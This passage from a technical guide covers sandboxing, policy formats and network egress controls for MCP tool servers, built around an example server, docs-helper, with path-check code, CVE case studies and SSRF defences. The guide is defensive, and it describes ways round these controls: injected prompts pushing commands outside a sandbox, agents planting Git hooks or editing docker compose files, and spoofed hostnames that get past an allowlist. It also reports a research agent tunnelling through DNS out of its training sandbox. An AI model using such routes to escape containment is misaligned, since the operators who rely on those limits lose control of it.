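The rule names the server because Docker matches tools by their bare names. Without that line, the rule would also permit an `open_issue` tool on any other server. The two `has` tests check that the argument exists before the last line compares it. Cedar can also set an expiry date for tool calls by comparing the time of the request with a fixed time. Cedar can't limit the files docs-helper opens on its own, because the gateway handles only the tool calls. A rule can check whether a tool is labelled read-only, but the labels come from the server or a catalogue, and Docker treats them as advisory.

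The sandbox section of Claude Code's JSON settings file lists paths for reading and writing, network domains, and credentials to hide. By default, shell commands can write only to a few directories, but they can read almost the whole computer unless the user blocks specific paths. Listing a domain without a port opens every port on that host, and the built-in proxy doesn't examine requests, so the file can't limit a command to issues in `acme/docs`. To protect a token, Claude Code can give a command a placeholder and have its proxy insert the real value only in requests to named hosts. The sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers, so an operator would have to run docs-helper in the separate sandbox runtime to get the file and network limits.

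**capgate** permissions are one-line strings. Docs-helper's would include `fs:read:/srv/docs/**` and `net:connect:api.github.com:443`. capgate compiles them into start-up options for Docker or for bubblewrap, a Linux sandboxing program. These options can allow more access than the permissions grant, for two reasons. Bubblewrap attaches whole directories and can't apply a pattern within one. capgate also merges the permissions of all a server's tools, so if one tool may write to a folder, the code of every other tool on that server may too.

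capgate doesn't enforce the network list itself. It can generate settings for a proxy or a firewall that the operator runs, along with a list of the rules the chosen program can't apply. The firewall option, for example, filters numeric addresses and can't follow a hostname such as `api.github.com` as its addresses change. When capgate's developers tried the notation on ten real MCP servers, they found two promises that no sandbox could keep, one of them a database server's promise to run only read-only transactions. capgate records these as assertions for someone else to check. A rule about one GitHub repository would have to go in the same category. The software is at version 0.0.4, so its users should expect changes.

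OpenShell's policy covers folders, hosts and web requests. Unlike the others, it also lists which programs may use each network entry, and a connection succeeds only if the destination and the calling program match the same entry. One example in NVIDIA's guide permits creating and editing issues in one repository while allowing full write access to another. OpenShell can also restrict which MCP tools an agent calls, but NVIDIA notes that it can't yet match their arguments, so an agent can call a permitted tool with any arguments. For docs-helper, the policy would therefore have to set the limit on the web request alone. Reviewers should also check the `enforcement` field, because the value `audit` records violations without blocking them.

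| Format | Folders | Host and port | Issues only in `acme/docs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's sandbox rules | which ones the sandbox may mount | yes | by web request |
| Cedar for MCP | only as a tool argument | no | by tool argument |
| Claude Code settings | for shell commands | yes | no |
| capgate | yes | with a separate proxy or firewall | no |
| OpenShell | yes | yes, per program | by web request |

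None of the five has a documented field for quotas like those in docs-helper's policy. An operator who wants all of docs-helper's limits would need at least two formats, such as OpenShell for the process and Cedar for the calls, plus a counter for the quotas. The two files can then become inconsistent, which is a reason to generate both from one source, as capgate does for its targets.

### Who may change the policy

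A server's limits usually come from more than one source. An administrator sets rules for the company, a project's files may contain more rules, and the user adds exceptions. It is dangerous to let the least trusted source expand the access that the others allow.

Docker's rule is simple. If an organization has a policy in force, only the organization can grant access, while anyone can take it away:

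access = organization allows − (organization denies ∪ local denies ∪ kit denies)

In an example from Docker's *Organization policies*, the company allows `git.example.com` and denies `paste.example.com`, while a policy for the Data team allows `packages.example.com` and `paste.example.com`. Members of the Data team can reach `git.example.com` and `packages.example.com`, but not `paste.example.com`, because the company-wide denial overrides the team's permission. A developer's local rule allowing `paste.example.com` has no effect either. Local rules and those that come with kits, which are reusable sandbox set-ups, cover only the network, so developers can't use them to narrow file access. The only local permission that takes effect is a developer's approval of a destination for which the organization's policy requires approval.

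OpenShell is stricter. When an administrator sets a global policy, it replaces every sandbox's policy, and NVIDIA's guide says OpenShell rejects policy changes to individual sandboxes until the administrator removes the global policy. This stops a sandbox's owner from widening its access, but also from restricting it further.

Claude Code combines settings in a more complicated way. For an ordinary setting, Anthropic ranks the sources from highest to lowest priority as the organization's managed settings, the command line, the user's local settings for the project, the project's shared settings, and the user's general settings. Claude Code merges lists from these sources, so if an administrator allows two paths, a developer can add a third, unless the administrator also sets a lock that makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's entries. Entries that deny access to credentials don't need a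 lock, because any source can add such an entry and none can remove another source's.

The order of priority has also caused problems. A setting in Claude Code controls whether the agent may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could allow such retries even if the user had turned them off. Now a project's files can't override that refusal or switch off file isolation.

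### Settings that arrive with the project

Project settings are risky because their author may be a stranger. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code with a common cause. In the most direct case, a developer opened a repository whose settings file defined a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. Claude Code read the settings at start-up, before prompting the user to confirm that they trusted the folder, and ran the hook without their consent. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs a project's configuration.

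Reading a file too early is a risk even if nothing in it is run, because a hostile file can trigger flaws in the program that interprets it. Anthropic advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet. For docs-helper, a policy file under `/srv/docs` should therefore have no effect, however official it looks.

The server must also be unable to edit its own policy. Docker's *AI governance* explains that Docker enforces its rules from outside the sandbox so that the agent can't change or bypass them. Claude Code's settings files can be in directories where the agent has to write, so its sandbox blocks shell commands from writing to those files, and no permission in the settings lifts the block. A user who turns off file isolation loses this protection, and a command could then change the settings to give itself more access on the next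 run. Anthropic recommends turning off file isolation only for work that the user trusts not to expand its own access.

An operator can avoid most of this by keeping docs-helper's policy in a directory such as `/etc/tool-policies`. The policy doesn't mention that directory, so default deny already prevents docs-helper from writing there.

### What a program can check before the policy takes effect

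A program can first check the form of a policy against a schema, a description of the permitted fields and values. Anthropic publishes one for Claude Code and links to it from the example settings file in its documentation. A text editor can use the schema to flag a misspelled field while someone is typing. OpenShell also rejects policies that include `..` in a file path or allow write access to the whole disk. But a schema check can't detect that an operator typed `/srv` instead of `/srv/docs`, since both are valid paths.

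A person might notice that mistake by comparing the new file with the old one. Because the policy is text, a version-control system can show reviewers which lines changed, and the team can require a second person's approval. capgate also attaches a hash of the server's identity and permissions to every compiled policy. The hash changes if a permission changes but not if someone only rewrites a tool's description, so an operator who sees a mismatch knows that the policy in force no longer matches the declared permissions.

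Reviewers can still misjudge what a small change does. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives an example in CEL, a language for writing conditions. The original rule allows ports 80 and 443 only in production. A rewrite that looks equivalent, `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`, allows port 443 everywhere because `&&` binds more tightly than `||`. Tests catch this only if they include port 443 outside production. Google released a verifier for such rules in August 2026, partly because AI agents now write policies and may fit them too closely to the existing tests.

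Verifiers of this kind compare policies over all possible requests. A new policy permits no more than the old one if

∀r: allow_new(r) ⇒ allow_old(r)

To prove this, the software looks for an exception, a request r for which

allow_new(r) ∧ ¬allow_old(r)

It translates both policies into a logical formula and passes that to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula has a solution. If there is no solution, the new policy grants nothing extra. A solution is a concrete request that the new policy would wrongly allow, which is more useful to a reviewer than just a report that the check failed.

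AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool, released in June 2025, that compares two Cedar policies and reports whether one is equivalent to the other, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning each allows something the other doesn't. In its example, a photo-sharing site lets owners see their own photos and lets everyone see public image files. A developer splits the rule into two permits and a forbid for private files. Because a forbid overrides every permit in Cedar, owners can no longer see their own private photos, and the tool reports that the new version is less permissive. This mistake is easy to make when tidying a policy. Moving the privacy condition into the permit for public images corrects it and makes the two versions equivalent.

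The translation into logic could contain errors, so Torlak proved the Cedar translation correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. If the solver works correctly and the data are well formed, the analysis finds every exception and reports no false ones. Building the framework took 158 hours for the models and 505 for the proofs. Torlak then modelled and proved five analyses in one working day, including the test of whether one policy allows everything another does. On eight sample applications, the median query took under 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications. AWS runs a Rust rewrite in production and tests it daily against the proved version.

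The guarantee depends on how much of a policy the software can translate. Google's verifier returns "inconclusive" if a possible error depends on a custom function it can't interpret. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a prover that checks whether the permissions it models stay within an operator's boundary, but it doesn't check anything it doesn't model. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy in Cedar policies that an AI model drafted from plain English. This can expose a bad draft, but an administrator still has to judge whether a plausible one matches what they meant.

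A short script can compare two versions of docs-helper's policy without a solver, because the format has no wildcards and the conditions are plain lists. The script checks that every new permit falls within an old one and that every old forbid is still in force. If both hold, the new policy can't permit anything the old one didn't. The script would have to compare the quotas and the expiry date separately, and it would reject some harmless rewrites, such as deleting a forbid along with the permit it restricted. In a file this short, a person can review those cases.

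## Enforcing limits on files

Docs-helper's own code can enforce the file rules in its policy by checking each path before opening it. The operating system can also enforce them by restricting the docs-helper process, regardless of what that code does.

If the path check has a bug, docs-helper can open any file that its user account can open. For this reason, *MCP-FS-03 — Filesystem Sandboxing*, part of MCP Server Security Standard's checklist for server developers, recommends the operating-system layer. According to *MCP-FS-01 — Path Allowlisting and Canonical Resolution*, from the same checklist, a container doesn't replace the path check. The operating system has to let docs-helper load its code from `/opt/docs-helper` and can't distinguish reads there at start-up from reads that answer a tool call, so only docs-helper can confine `read_file` to `/srv/docs`.

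### Checking a path

A path arrives as text, and many different texts can lead to the same file. `/srv/docs/out/../install.md` is another way to write `/srv/docs/install.md`, because `..` means the directory above. A symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another path, can lead anywhere on the disk. Docs-helper therefore has to work out where a request leads before deciding whether to allow it. In Python, the check takes four lines:

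```python
base = Path("/srv/docs").resolve()
target = (base / requested).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(base):
    raise PermissionError("outside /srv/docs")
```

The expression `base / requested` makes a relative path absolute. If the request is already absolute, Python discards the base, which is safe here because the third line tests the result. `resolve()` follows every link and removes every `..`. The base needs resolving too, because if `/srv/docs` were an unresolved link, no resolved path would begin with it and docs-helper would refuse every request.

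Anthropic warns that a server must resolve links before it validates the path. If it validated the path first, it would approve a link inside the permitted directory and then follow it, even if the link's target were outside.

`is_relative_to` compares whole directory names, so it treats `/srv/docs-private` as outside `/srv/docs` because `docs-private` and `docs` are different names. A text prefix check would wrongly treat it as inside, because `/srv/docs-private` starts with `/srv/docs`.

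| Request | After resolving | Text comparison | Comparison by directory name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/docs/install.md` | unchanged | allow | allow |
| `/srv/docs/../payroll.csv` | `/srv/payroll.csv` | refuse | refuse |
| `/srv/docs-private/plan.md` | unchanged | allow (wrong) | refuse |
| `/srv/docs/draft.md`, a link to `/srv/docs-private/draft.md` | `/srv/docs-private/draft.md` | allow (wrong) | refuse |

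Some developers just reject any request that contains `..`. The MCP Server Security Standard lists this check as a warning sign because attackers can easily get around it. The check also blocks harmless names such as `1.0..2.0`.

The policy's `forbid` entry for `/srv/docs/.env` must also be checked against the resolved path. Otherwise, a link named `notes.md` that points to `.env` would pass, because `notes.md` isn't on the forbidden list.

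Developers can use the official Python kit's `safe_join` function instead of writing this code themselves. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents the function, which resolves the path and compares it by component. The function also rejects absolute paths, so docs-helper's clients would have to ask for `install.md` instead of `/srv/docs/install.md`.

### Closing the gap between check and use

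The check is valid only at the moment it runs. Before docs-helper opens the file, another program could replace a directory on the path with a link, and docs-helper would then open something it never checked. Neil (2025) describes this as a time-of-check/time-of-use race in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*. The risk is small if only a few trusted people can edit `/srv/docs`, but larger if an agent with a command line is working in the same directory.

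Docs-helper can avoid the race by keeping the directory open instead of looking it up by name each time. At start-up it opens `/srv/docs` and receives a file descriptor, a handle that stays attached to that directory even if someone renames it. It then opens `install.md` relative to that handle, using a system call that Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* documents. With the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call fails if any part of the path leads outside the directory. The kernel resolves the path and opens the file in one operation, so another program cannot swap anything in between.

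Unlike the Python check, the option rejects every link with an absolute target, even one that leads back into `/srv/docs`. It still allows the path to cross mount points, where an administrator has attached another directory, unless `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` is also set. Go 1.24 added `os.Root`, which accepts links that stay inside the directory.

The documentation for `safe_join` acknowledges the race, giving the example of a directory swapped for a link, and advises opening the file with the option `O_NOFOLLOW` or using the platform's own confinement functions. `O_NOFOLLOW` alone wouldn't protect against that swap, because it affects only the last component of a path, according to the Linux man-pages. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* describes a method that works, in which the program opens each directory from the handle of the one before and refuses links at every step. This is harder in Node.js, which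 runs JavaScript outside the browser, because its file functions, as Neil notes, don't include the ones that open a file relative to a handle.

### Flaws in real file servers

The reference filesystem server that Anthropic published for MCP runs on Node.js and takes a list of allowed directories at start-up. *EscapeRoute*, by Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, describes two flaws in how the server enforced that list. Beber reported both on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a patch on 1 July.

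CVE-2025-53110 was the text comparison described above. A directory beside the allowed one passed the check if its name began with the allowed directory's name. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* reports noticing the same comparison during a quick review of the source code. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*, the patch replaced the comparison with a new function that tests whether a path lies within an allowed directory.

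CVE-2025-53109 is more instructive because the server did resolve links and detect when one led outside the allowed directories. It raised an error to refuse the request, but the surrounding code caught that error with a handler meant for files that don't exist yet. Because a new file has no real path to resolve, the handler checked the parent directory instead. It did the same after the refusal, found that the link's parent was allowed, and let the request through. The handler should have checked the parent directory only when the error meant "no such file", not when it meant "outside the allowed directories". OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) gives this flaw the same 7.3 rating, and version 2025.7.1 fixes both flaws.

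During Beber's tests, Claude opened a directory and then looked up its list of allowed directories. It saw that the directory wasn't on the list and commented that this might be a security vulnerability.

The server's current code for writing files, which Glama's *write_file* reproduces, also guards against links. The server first tries to create the file in a mode that fails if anything of that name exists, including a link. If that fails because the name is taken, the server writes a temporary file with a random name and renames it over the old one, which replaces a link instead of following it. This protects only the last component of the path. Both steps still find the parent directory by name, so the server could write to the wrong place if another program swapped that directory at the right moment.

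Similar mistakes still occur. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, reported in September that another file server refused to read a file through a link but returned the same file's contents in a search. The server checked the folder where the search began but not the entries the search found. The fix is to resolve and check every entry. Eve also checked several other file servers and found that the reference server and two more already do this.

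In all three cases, the developers had written a check, but it was flawed. If the operating system had hidden everything except the permitted directories, the faulty servers could not have opened files outside them.

### What each operating-system mechanism restricts

**Mounts and namespaces.** Linux can give a process its own view of the file system, called a mount namespace. The sandboxing program bubblewrap starts with an empty one, according to Arch Linux's *bwrap*, and adds only the directories on its command line. For docs-helper, the file options might look like this:

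```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr/lib /usr/lib \
      --ro-bind /etc/ssl/certs /etc/ssl/certs \
      --ro-bind /opt/docs-helper /opt/docs-helper \
      --ro-bind /srv/docs /srv/docs \
      --bind /srv/docs/out /srv/docs/out \
      /opt/docs-helper/start
```

`--ro-bind` makes a directory readable and `--bind` makes it writable too. The order matters because later entries cover earlier ones. If the last two directories were swapped, `/srv/docs/out` would be read-only. Many Linux systems would need another line or two for the program that loads shared libraries. Inside this sandbox, `/srv/docs-private` and the user's home directory don't exist. According to bubblewrap's *README.md*, the program is a tool for building sandboxes and has no security policy of its own, so a careless command line gives little protection.

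**Landlock** is part of the Linux kernel that lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. Each rule names a directory and the actions the process may take below it (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). Landlock has separate rights for reading, writing, creating, deleting and truncating (cutting a file short). After applying a set of rules, a process can add more restrictions but can't remove any. A small launcher should apply the rules before it starts docs-helper, so that the limit doesn't depend on docs-helper's own code.

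Landlock can't make an exception for a file inside a permitted directory. Within one set of rules, it allows an action if any rule along the path allows it, so permission to read `/srv/docs` includes `/srv/docs/.env`. The bubblewrap command above has the same gap. The simplest fix is to keep passwords out of the documentation directory.

**Seatbelt** similarly restricts a process on macOS to the operations its profile permits. The sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, but users can run it in WSL2, Microsoft's environment for running Linux on Windows.

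With AppArmor and SELinux, an administrator sets the rules for a program across the whole system. AppArmor identifies files by path and SELinux by labels attached to them. The NSA recommends AppArmor, SELinux or seccomp for isolating tools on Linux, and AppContainers on Windows.

Seccomp can't enforce docs-helper's file rules by itself. It filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, so it can block whole types of operation. But a program passes a file path to the kernel as an address in memory, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that filters can't follow such addresses. If they could, a program might change the path after the check, which is the race described earlier. The documentation says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". The main use of filtering is to reduce the number of kernel functions an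 attacker could try to exploit.

**Containers, gVisor and virtual machines** package a program with a whole file system. A container uses namespaces but shares the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host, so the contained program rarely interacts with the host's kernel directly. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel.

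### Strength, start-up cost and compatibility

| Mechanism | Kernel the program uses | Start-up cost | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| bubblewrap | host's | low | some systems block the namespaces it needs |
| Seatbelt | host's | low | macOS only |
| Landlock | host's | low | older kernels lack some rights |
| AppArmor, SELinux | host's | low | an administrator has to install the rules |
| Container | host's | container start | needs an image and container software |
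| gVisor | its own, on top of the host's | container start | some programs need unsupported system calls |
| Virtual machine | its own | full boot | programs on the host are harder to reach |

The kernel column is a rough guide to strength. A program that uses the host's kernel can escape through a flaw in that kernel, while a program in a virtual machine would also need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. The MCP Server Security Standard likewise ranks virtual machines above containers, and containers above chroot, an old Unix function that changes which directory a process treats as the top of the disk.

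This ranking assumes that nobody can switch the boundary off. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the boundary for each command, and Anthropic notes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can cause a command to run outside the sandbox. In the first version of Claude Cowork, which ran entirely inside its virtual machine, no component could make an exception.

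Start-up time matters less for a tool server than for a coding agent's commands. Anthropic compares start-up across its own products in words rather than figures, as a "low-latency native sandbox", a container start and a full virtual machine boot. Claude Code may run hundreds of commands in a session, so even a short delay on each would add up. Docs-helper keeps running after it starts, so its user would wait for a virtual machine to boot only once.

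Compatibility often decides the choice. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default AppArmor rules have stopped bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so an administrator has to add an exception. Any failure while Cowork's virtual machine was starting made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

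An operator also has to decide what happens when a sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without one, unless an administrator changes a setting to make it exit instead. The sample code in the Landlock documentation also prints a message and continues unrestricted if the kernel doesn't support Landlock. Salaün recommends using whatever protection the running kernel offers, which is sensible for a developer who ships one program to many different machines. But an operator who relies on the limit may then have a policy that isn't in force. Docs-helper's launcher should refuse to start the server unless every restriction is in place.

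### Read and write access

A common mistake is to restrict writes but not reads. Claude Code's sandbox does this by default, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that commands can read credential files because the sandbox has no built-in list of files to hide. The default makes sense for a coding agent that needs compilers and libraries from all over the disk. Docs-helper needs only five directories, so its operator can start with no read access and add those.

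For each shared folder, the operator then chooses one of Cowork's three modes: read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. `/srv/docs` should be read-only, and `/srv/docs/out` should be read-write without deletion because the policy's `write` mode requires it. Bubblewrap can't make a directory writable without also allowing deletion. A launcher inside the bubblewrap sandbox could add Landlock rules that let docs-helper create and write files below `/srv/docs/out` but not remove them.

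That rule conflicts with the safer way of overwriting files, in which docs-helper would write a temporary file and rename it over the old report. Landlock's right to remove a file also covers renaming it, so Landlock would block the rename. The developer could avoid overwriting by giving every report a new name.

How much of the disk is shared matters more than the type of sandbox. A virtual machine does little to protect the host's files if the whole disk is visible inside it. After researchers broke out of Claude Cowork's sandbox, TechRadar reported that they advised sharing only the folders the user had connected.

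### Getting work done outside the sandbox

The limits on a sandboxed process normally extend to any program it starts. Landlock's restrictions, for example, pass to every child process. Bubblewrap also turns off setuid programs, which run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them and have traditionally been a way to escape such restrictions.

Inheritance doesn't help when a sandboxed process asks a program outside the sandbox to do the work. The usual example is the Docker socket, a connection to the background service that manages containers. That service typically has full control of the host, so the MCP Server Security Standard forbids making the socket available in a server's container. Similarly, when a Linux program on WSL2 launches a Windows program, WSL passes the request to Windows through a socket, and the Windows program runs outside the Linux sandbox. Claude Code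 has an optional seccomp filter that blocks such sockets.

A file can have the same effect as a socket if a more privileged program later runs it. For example, an agent that can write anywhere in a project folder could add a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically when the developer next commits a change. The hook would run with the developer's full access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to hooks, shell start-up files, code editors' settings folders and its own configuration. It also stops commands from creating the files that would make Git treat the working folder as a repository with its own settings.

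Anthropic gives a less obvious case, in which a user exempts a program such as `docker compose` from the sandbox because it doesn't work inside. `docker compose` reads its instructions from a file in the project folder, so the agent can edit that file and then run `docker compose` with the user's full access.

Docs-helper can write only to `/srv/docs/out`, so its operator needs to find out which programs use that folder. A web server that displays the reports as plain pages is fairly safe. But if a nightly job runs any script it finds there, docs-helper could get code run by writing a script to the folder.

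### Fewer prompts, but not fewer valid writes

When Anthropic added the operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because most commands could run within its limits without the user's approval.

The figure suggests that a fixed boundary can replace most of the decisions that Claude Code used to leave to its users, who approved nearly all of them. It measures only interruptions, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

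A sandbox allows any write within its limits, whether useful or harmful. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could still damage everything in the workspace folder. Docs-helper could likewise erase the contents of every report in `/srv/docs/out` while staying well below its daily quota of 50 megabytes. The operator could then recover the reports only from copies kept where docs-helper can't write.

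## Enforcing limits on the network

Even with its file rules, docs-helper could send every page under `/srv/docs` to any machine on the internet. To prevent this, the operator removes the process's route to the network, leaving only a connection to an egress proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, makes outbound connections for the process, and blocks those the policy doesn't allow.

### Removing the direct route

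On Linux, the operator can add `--unshare-net` to docs-helper's bubblewrap command. The process then starts in its own network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no link to the outside.

This also cuts docs-helper off from the proxy, so the launcher has to provide another way to reach it. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running coding agents, uses a Unix socket, which connects programs on the same machine. A small program inside the sandbox listens on the port where tools expect to find a proxy and forwards everything through the socket to the real proxy outside. In this design, each sandbox's socket is visible to other sandboxes, so every connection must also present its own sandbox's random token. Otherwise, one agent could use another agent's proxy and gain that agent's permissions.

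Programs read the proxy's address from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, but setting these variables doesn't force programs to use the proxy. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore them. Because docs-helper has no direct route to the internet, a library that ignores the variables fails to connect instead of bypassing the proxy.

The restriction also has to hold when the allowlist is empty. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, fixed in version 0.0.16, in the software behind Claude Code's sandbox. If a policy listed no allowed domains, the software didn't properly enforce the network limit, so the strictest policy could leave the network open.

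### One permitted and one refused connection

Suppose the model calls `open_issue` for `acme/docs`. Docs-helper connects to the proxy and asks for a tunnel to GitHub:

```
CONNECT api.github.com:443
```

The proxy finds the host and port in the policy, looks up GitHub's address and connects to it. It then decrypts the request from docs-helper, reads `POST /repos/acme/docs/issues`, and finds that method and path in the policy too. It encrypts the request again, sends it to GitHub and passes the reply back to docs-helper.

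Suppose a compromised library in docs-helper tries to connect to `files.example.net:443`. No permit matches, so the proxy returns 403, the HTTP code for "forbidden". It should do this before looking up the host's address, because the lookup could send the hostname, which can contain stolen data, to a server run by the domain's owner.

The proxy would allow the connection for a request to open an issue in `acme/website`, because the host is permitted, but would refuse the request after decrypting it. NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* demonstrates both kinds of refusal on the same GitHub address. The proxy rejects the connection when there is no network policy. Under a read-only policy, it allows a read request but returns a 403 for a request to create an issue.

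A clear refusal also helps the program that receives it. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, includes the reason in its 403 response, so tools fail immediately instead of hanging.

### Traffic that isn't HTTP

Docs-helper uses only HTTPS, so it still works if the sandbox blocks everything else. Other programs may need SSH or a database connection. In Claude Code's sandbox, tools that ignore the proxy variables can't connect even to an allowed host, and traffic that doesn't use TCP, such as `ping`, can't leave at all. Docker's *Local policy* describes a proxy on the host that carries all outbound TCP traffic, including SSH. Docker blocks UDP unless the user turns on an experimental feature, and it always blocks ICMP, the protocol `ping` uses.

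The MCP fetch server, which retrieves web pages, needs an extra package for the SOCKS proxy protocol before it can connect from inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, according to gradion-ai's documentation.

When a tool server doesn't work with the proxy, it is better to add a relay for the one host and port it needs, such as a database's, than to exclude the server from the sandbox. Excluding it would also give it the user's full access to files.

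DNS, the system that turns names into addresses, is easy to overlook. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, which its network filter didn't cover. If the proxy does all the lookups, and only for permitted names, docs-helper doesn't need access to a DNS server.

### What the proxy can check

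| Level | What the proxy sees for docs-helper | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Address | a numeric address and port 443 | which service the connection is for |
| Hostname | `api.github.com`, port 443 | which repository or account |
| Request | `POST /repos/acme/docs/issues` | whether the issue's text should leave the company |

Address rules suit services with fixed addresses, but large services change theirs. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, warns that operators must update such rules regularly or use software that follows DNS changes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) calls address rules insufficient for outside services.

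A hostname rule avoids this problem, but a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the hostname the client gives it. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to get past the allowlist by giving the proxy a permitted hostname and using a different one inside the encrypted connection. This can work when one hosting network serves both hosts. The proxy can prevent it by decrypting the connection and checking that the names match.

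Decryption also lets the proxy check the method and path of each request. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy for MCP that lists specific URLs and access methods. Enforcing that list on HTTPS traffic requires decrypting it.

To decrypt the traffic, the proxy has to impersonate GitHub. It presents docs-helper with a certificate for `api.github.com` that it has signed itself, and the operator has to install the proxy's signing certificate in the sandbox so that docs-helper accepts it. Anyone who stole the signing key could impersonate any site to docs-helper. The proxy can also read the GitHub token and the full text of every issue. Since docs-helper no longer receives GitHub's real certificate, the proxy has to verify it; otherwise the connection would be less secure than it was without inspection.

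Some programs reject substitute certificates. On macOS, tools written in Go, including GitHub's command-line tool, may fail certificate checks in Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic documents a workaround, the `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` setting, for users who run their own decrypting proxy. The setting weakens network isolation in exchange for protection elsewhere.

An operator can limit these drawbacks by decrypting traffic only where a rule requires it. NVIDIA's OpenShell decrypts connections to endpoints that the policy marks as `rest` and passes other connections through without inspecting them. Claude Code's built-in proxy has an experimental option to decrypt traffic, but only to insert credentials. Docs-helper needs decryption because its policy permits only one request on one host. For a server that may use everything on a host, checking the hostname could be enough.

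### Server-side request forgery

An attacker can use a tool that fetches web pages to attack the network it runs in. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request to a destination the attacker chooses. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* explains that the request comes from the server itself, which typically has broader access than an outsider. For example, the server may be able to open an intranet page that isn't visible from the internet.

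Docs-helper's `check_url` tool, which the operator removed during the inventory, would have carried this risk because the model supplies the URL and a poisoned page can influence the model. The most serious target is usually the cloud metadata service at `169.254.169.254`. It gives a virtual machine information about itself, which can include credentials for the company's cloud account.

Several MCP servers have had this flaw. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) uses the example of Markdownify, whose web page conversion tool had CVE-2025-5276. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* discusses cases in mcp-atlassian and Microsoft's MarkItDown. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, cites public reports about a fetch server in the MCP project's own repository and about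 Microsoft's browser-automation server. Syed's document is an Internet-Draft, which is a working paper and not a standard, and it expired on 3 December 2026. But it correctly describes the flaw, in which the server passes a URL to its web client without validating the address behind it.

A rule that blocks only the text `169.254.169.254` can be bypassed. The same address can be written in several notations, and an ordinary-looking name can point to it. A permitted page can also redirect the client to an internal address. In DNS rebinding, a name resolves to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. This is similar to the race between checking a file path and opening it.

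The MCP Server Security Standard's *MCP-NET-01* requires servers that fetch URLs to either use an allowlist or block private, local and metadata addresses. But its sample code does not prevent DNS rebinding, because it looks up the name, checks the result and returns `True`, after which the web client would normally look up the name again. The sample also checks only one address, though a name may have several.

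### Closing the gaps in order

The proxy can close these gaps if it performs the checks in this order:

1. Compare the hostname and port with the policy, and refuse anything that isn't listed.
2. Look up the name once.
3. Refuse the connection if any address returned is internal.
4. Connect to one of the addresses just checked, without another lookup.
5. Verify the server's certificate against the original hostname.
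6. Treat every redirect as a new request and start again.

In Python, the first four look like this:

```python
def open_connection(host, port):
    if (host, port) not in ALLOWED:
        raise PermissionError("destination not in policy")
    found = socket.getaddrinfo(host, port, type=socket.SOCK_STREAM)
    addresses = [entry[4][0] for entry in found]
    if not all(ipaddress.ip_address(a).is_global for a in addresses):
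        raise PermissionError("internal address")
    return socket.create_connection((addresses[0], port))
```

The last line uses the numeric address, so a change in DNS after the check has no effect. Model Context Protocol advises developers not to write their own address validation, because attackers use unusual notations that homemade parsers miss. Here the lookup has already converted the address to standard form, and a library classifies it. Testing for `is_global` is also safer than listing forbidden ranges. The standard's sample code tests whether an address is private, loopback or link-local, so it would let through `100.64.0.0/10`, a range for shared internal networks that Python doesn't count as private.

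Redirects are easier to control at the proxy than in the tool server's code. If GitHub redirected docs-helper to another host, docs-helper would have to request a new connection through the proxy, which would check it like any other. Syed recommends that servers not follow redirects by default, and that they validate every destination if they do.

The docs-helper server can connect only to `api.github.com`, so it has little exposure to DNS rebinding. An attacker would have to change GitHub's DNS records or interfere with the lookup. The address check matters most for servers that are allowed to connect to many hosts. Even for those servers, it protects only the internal network and doesn't stop data from going to a public site.

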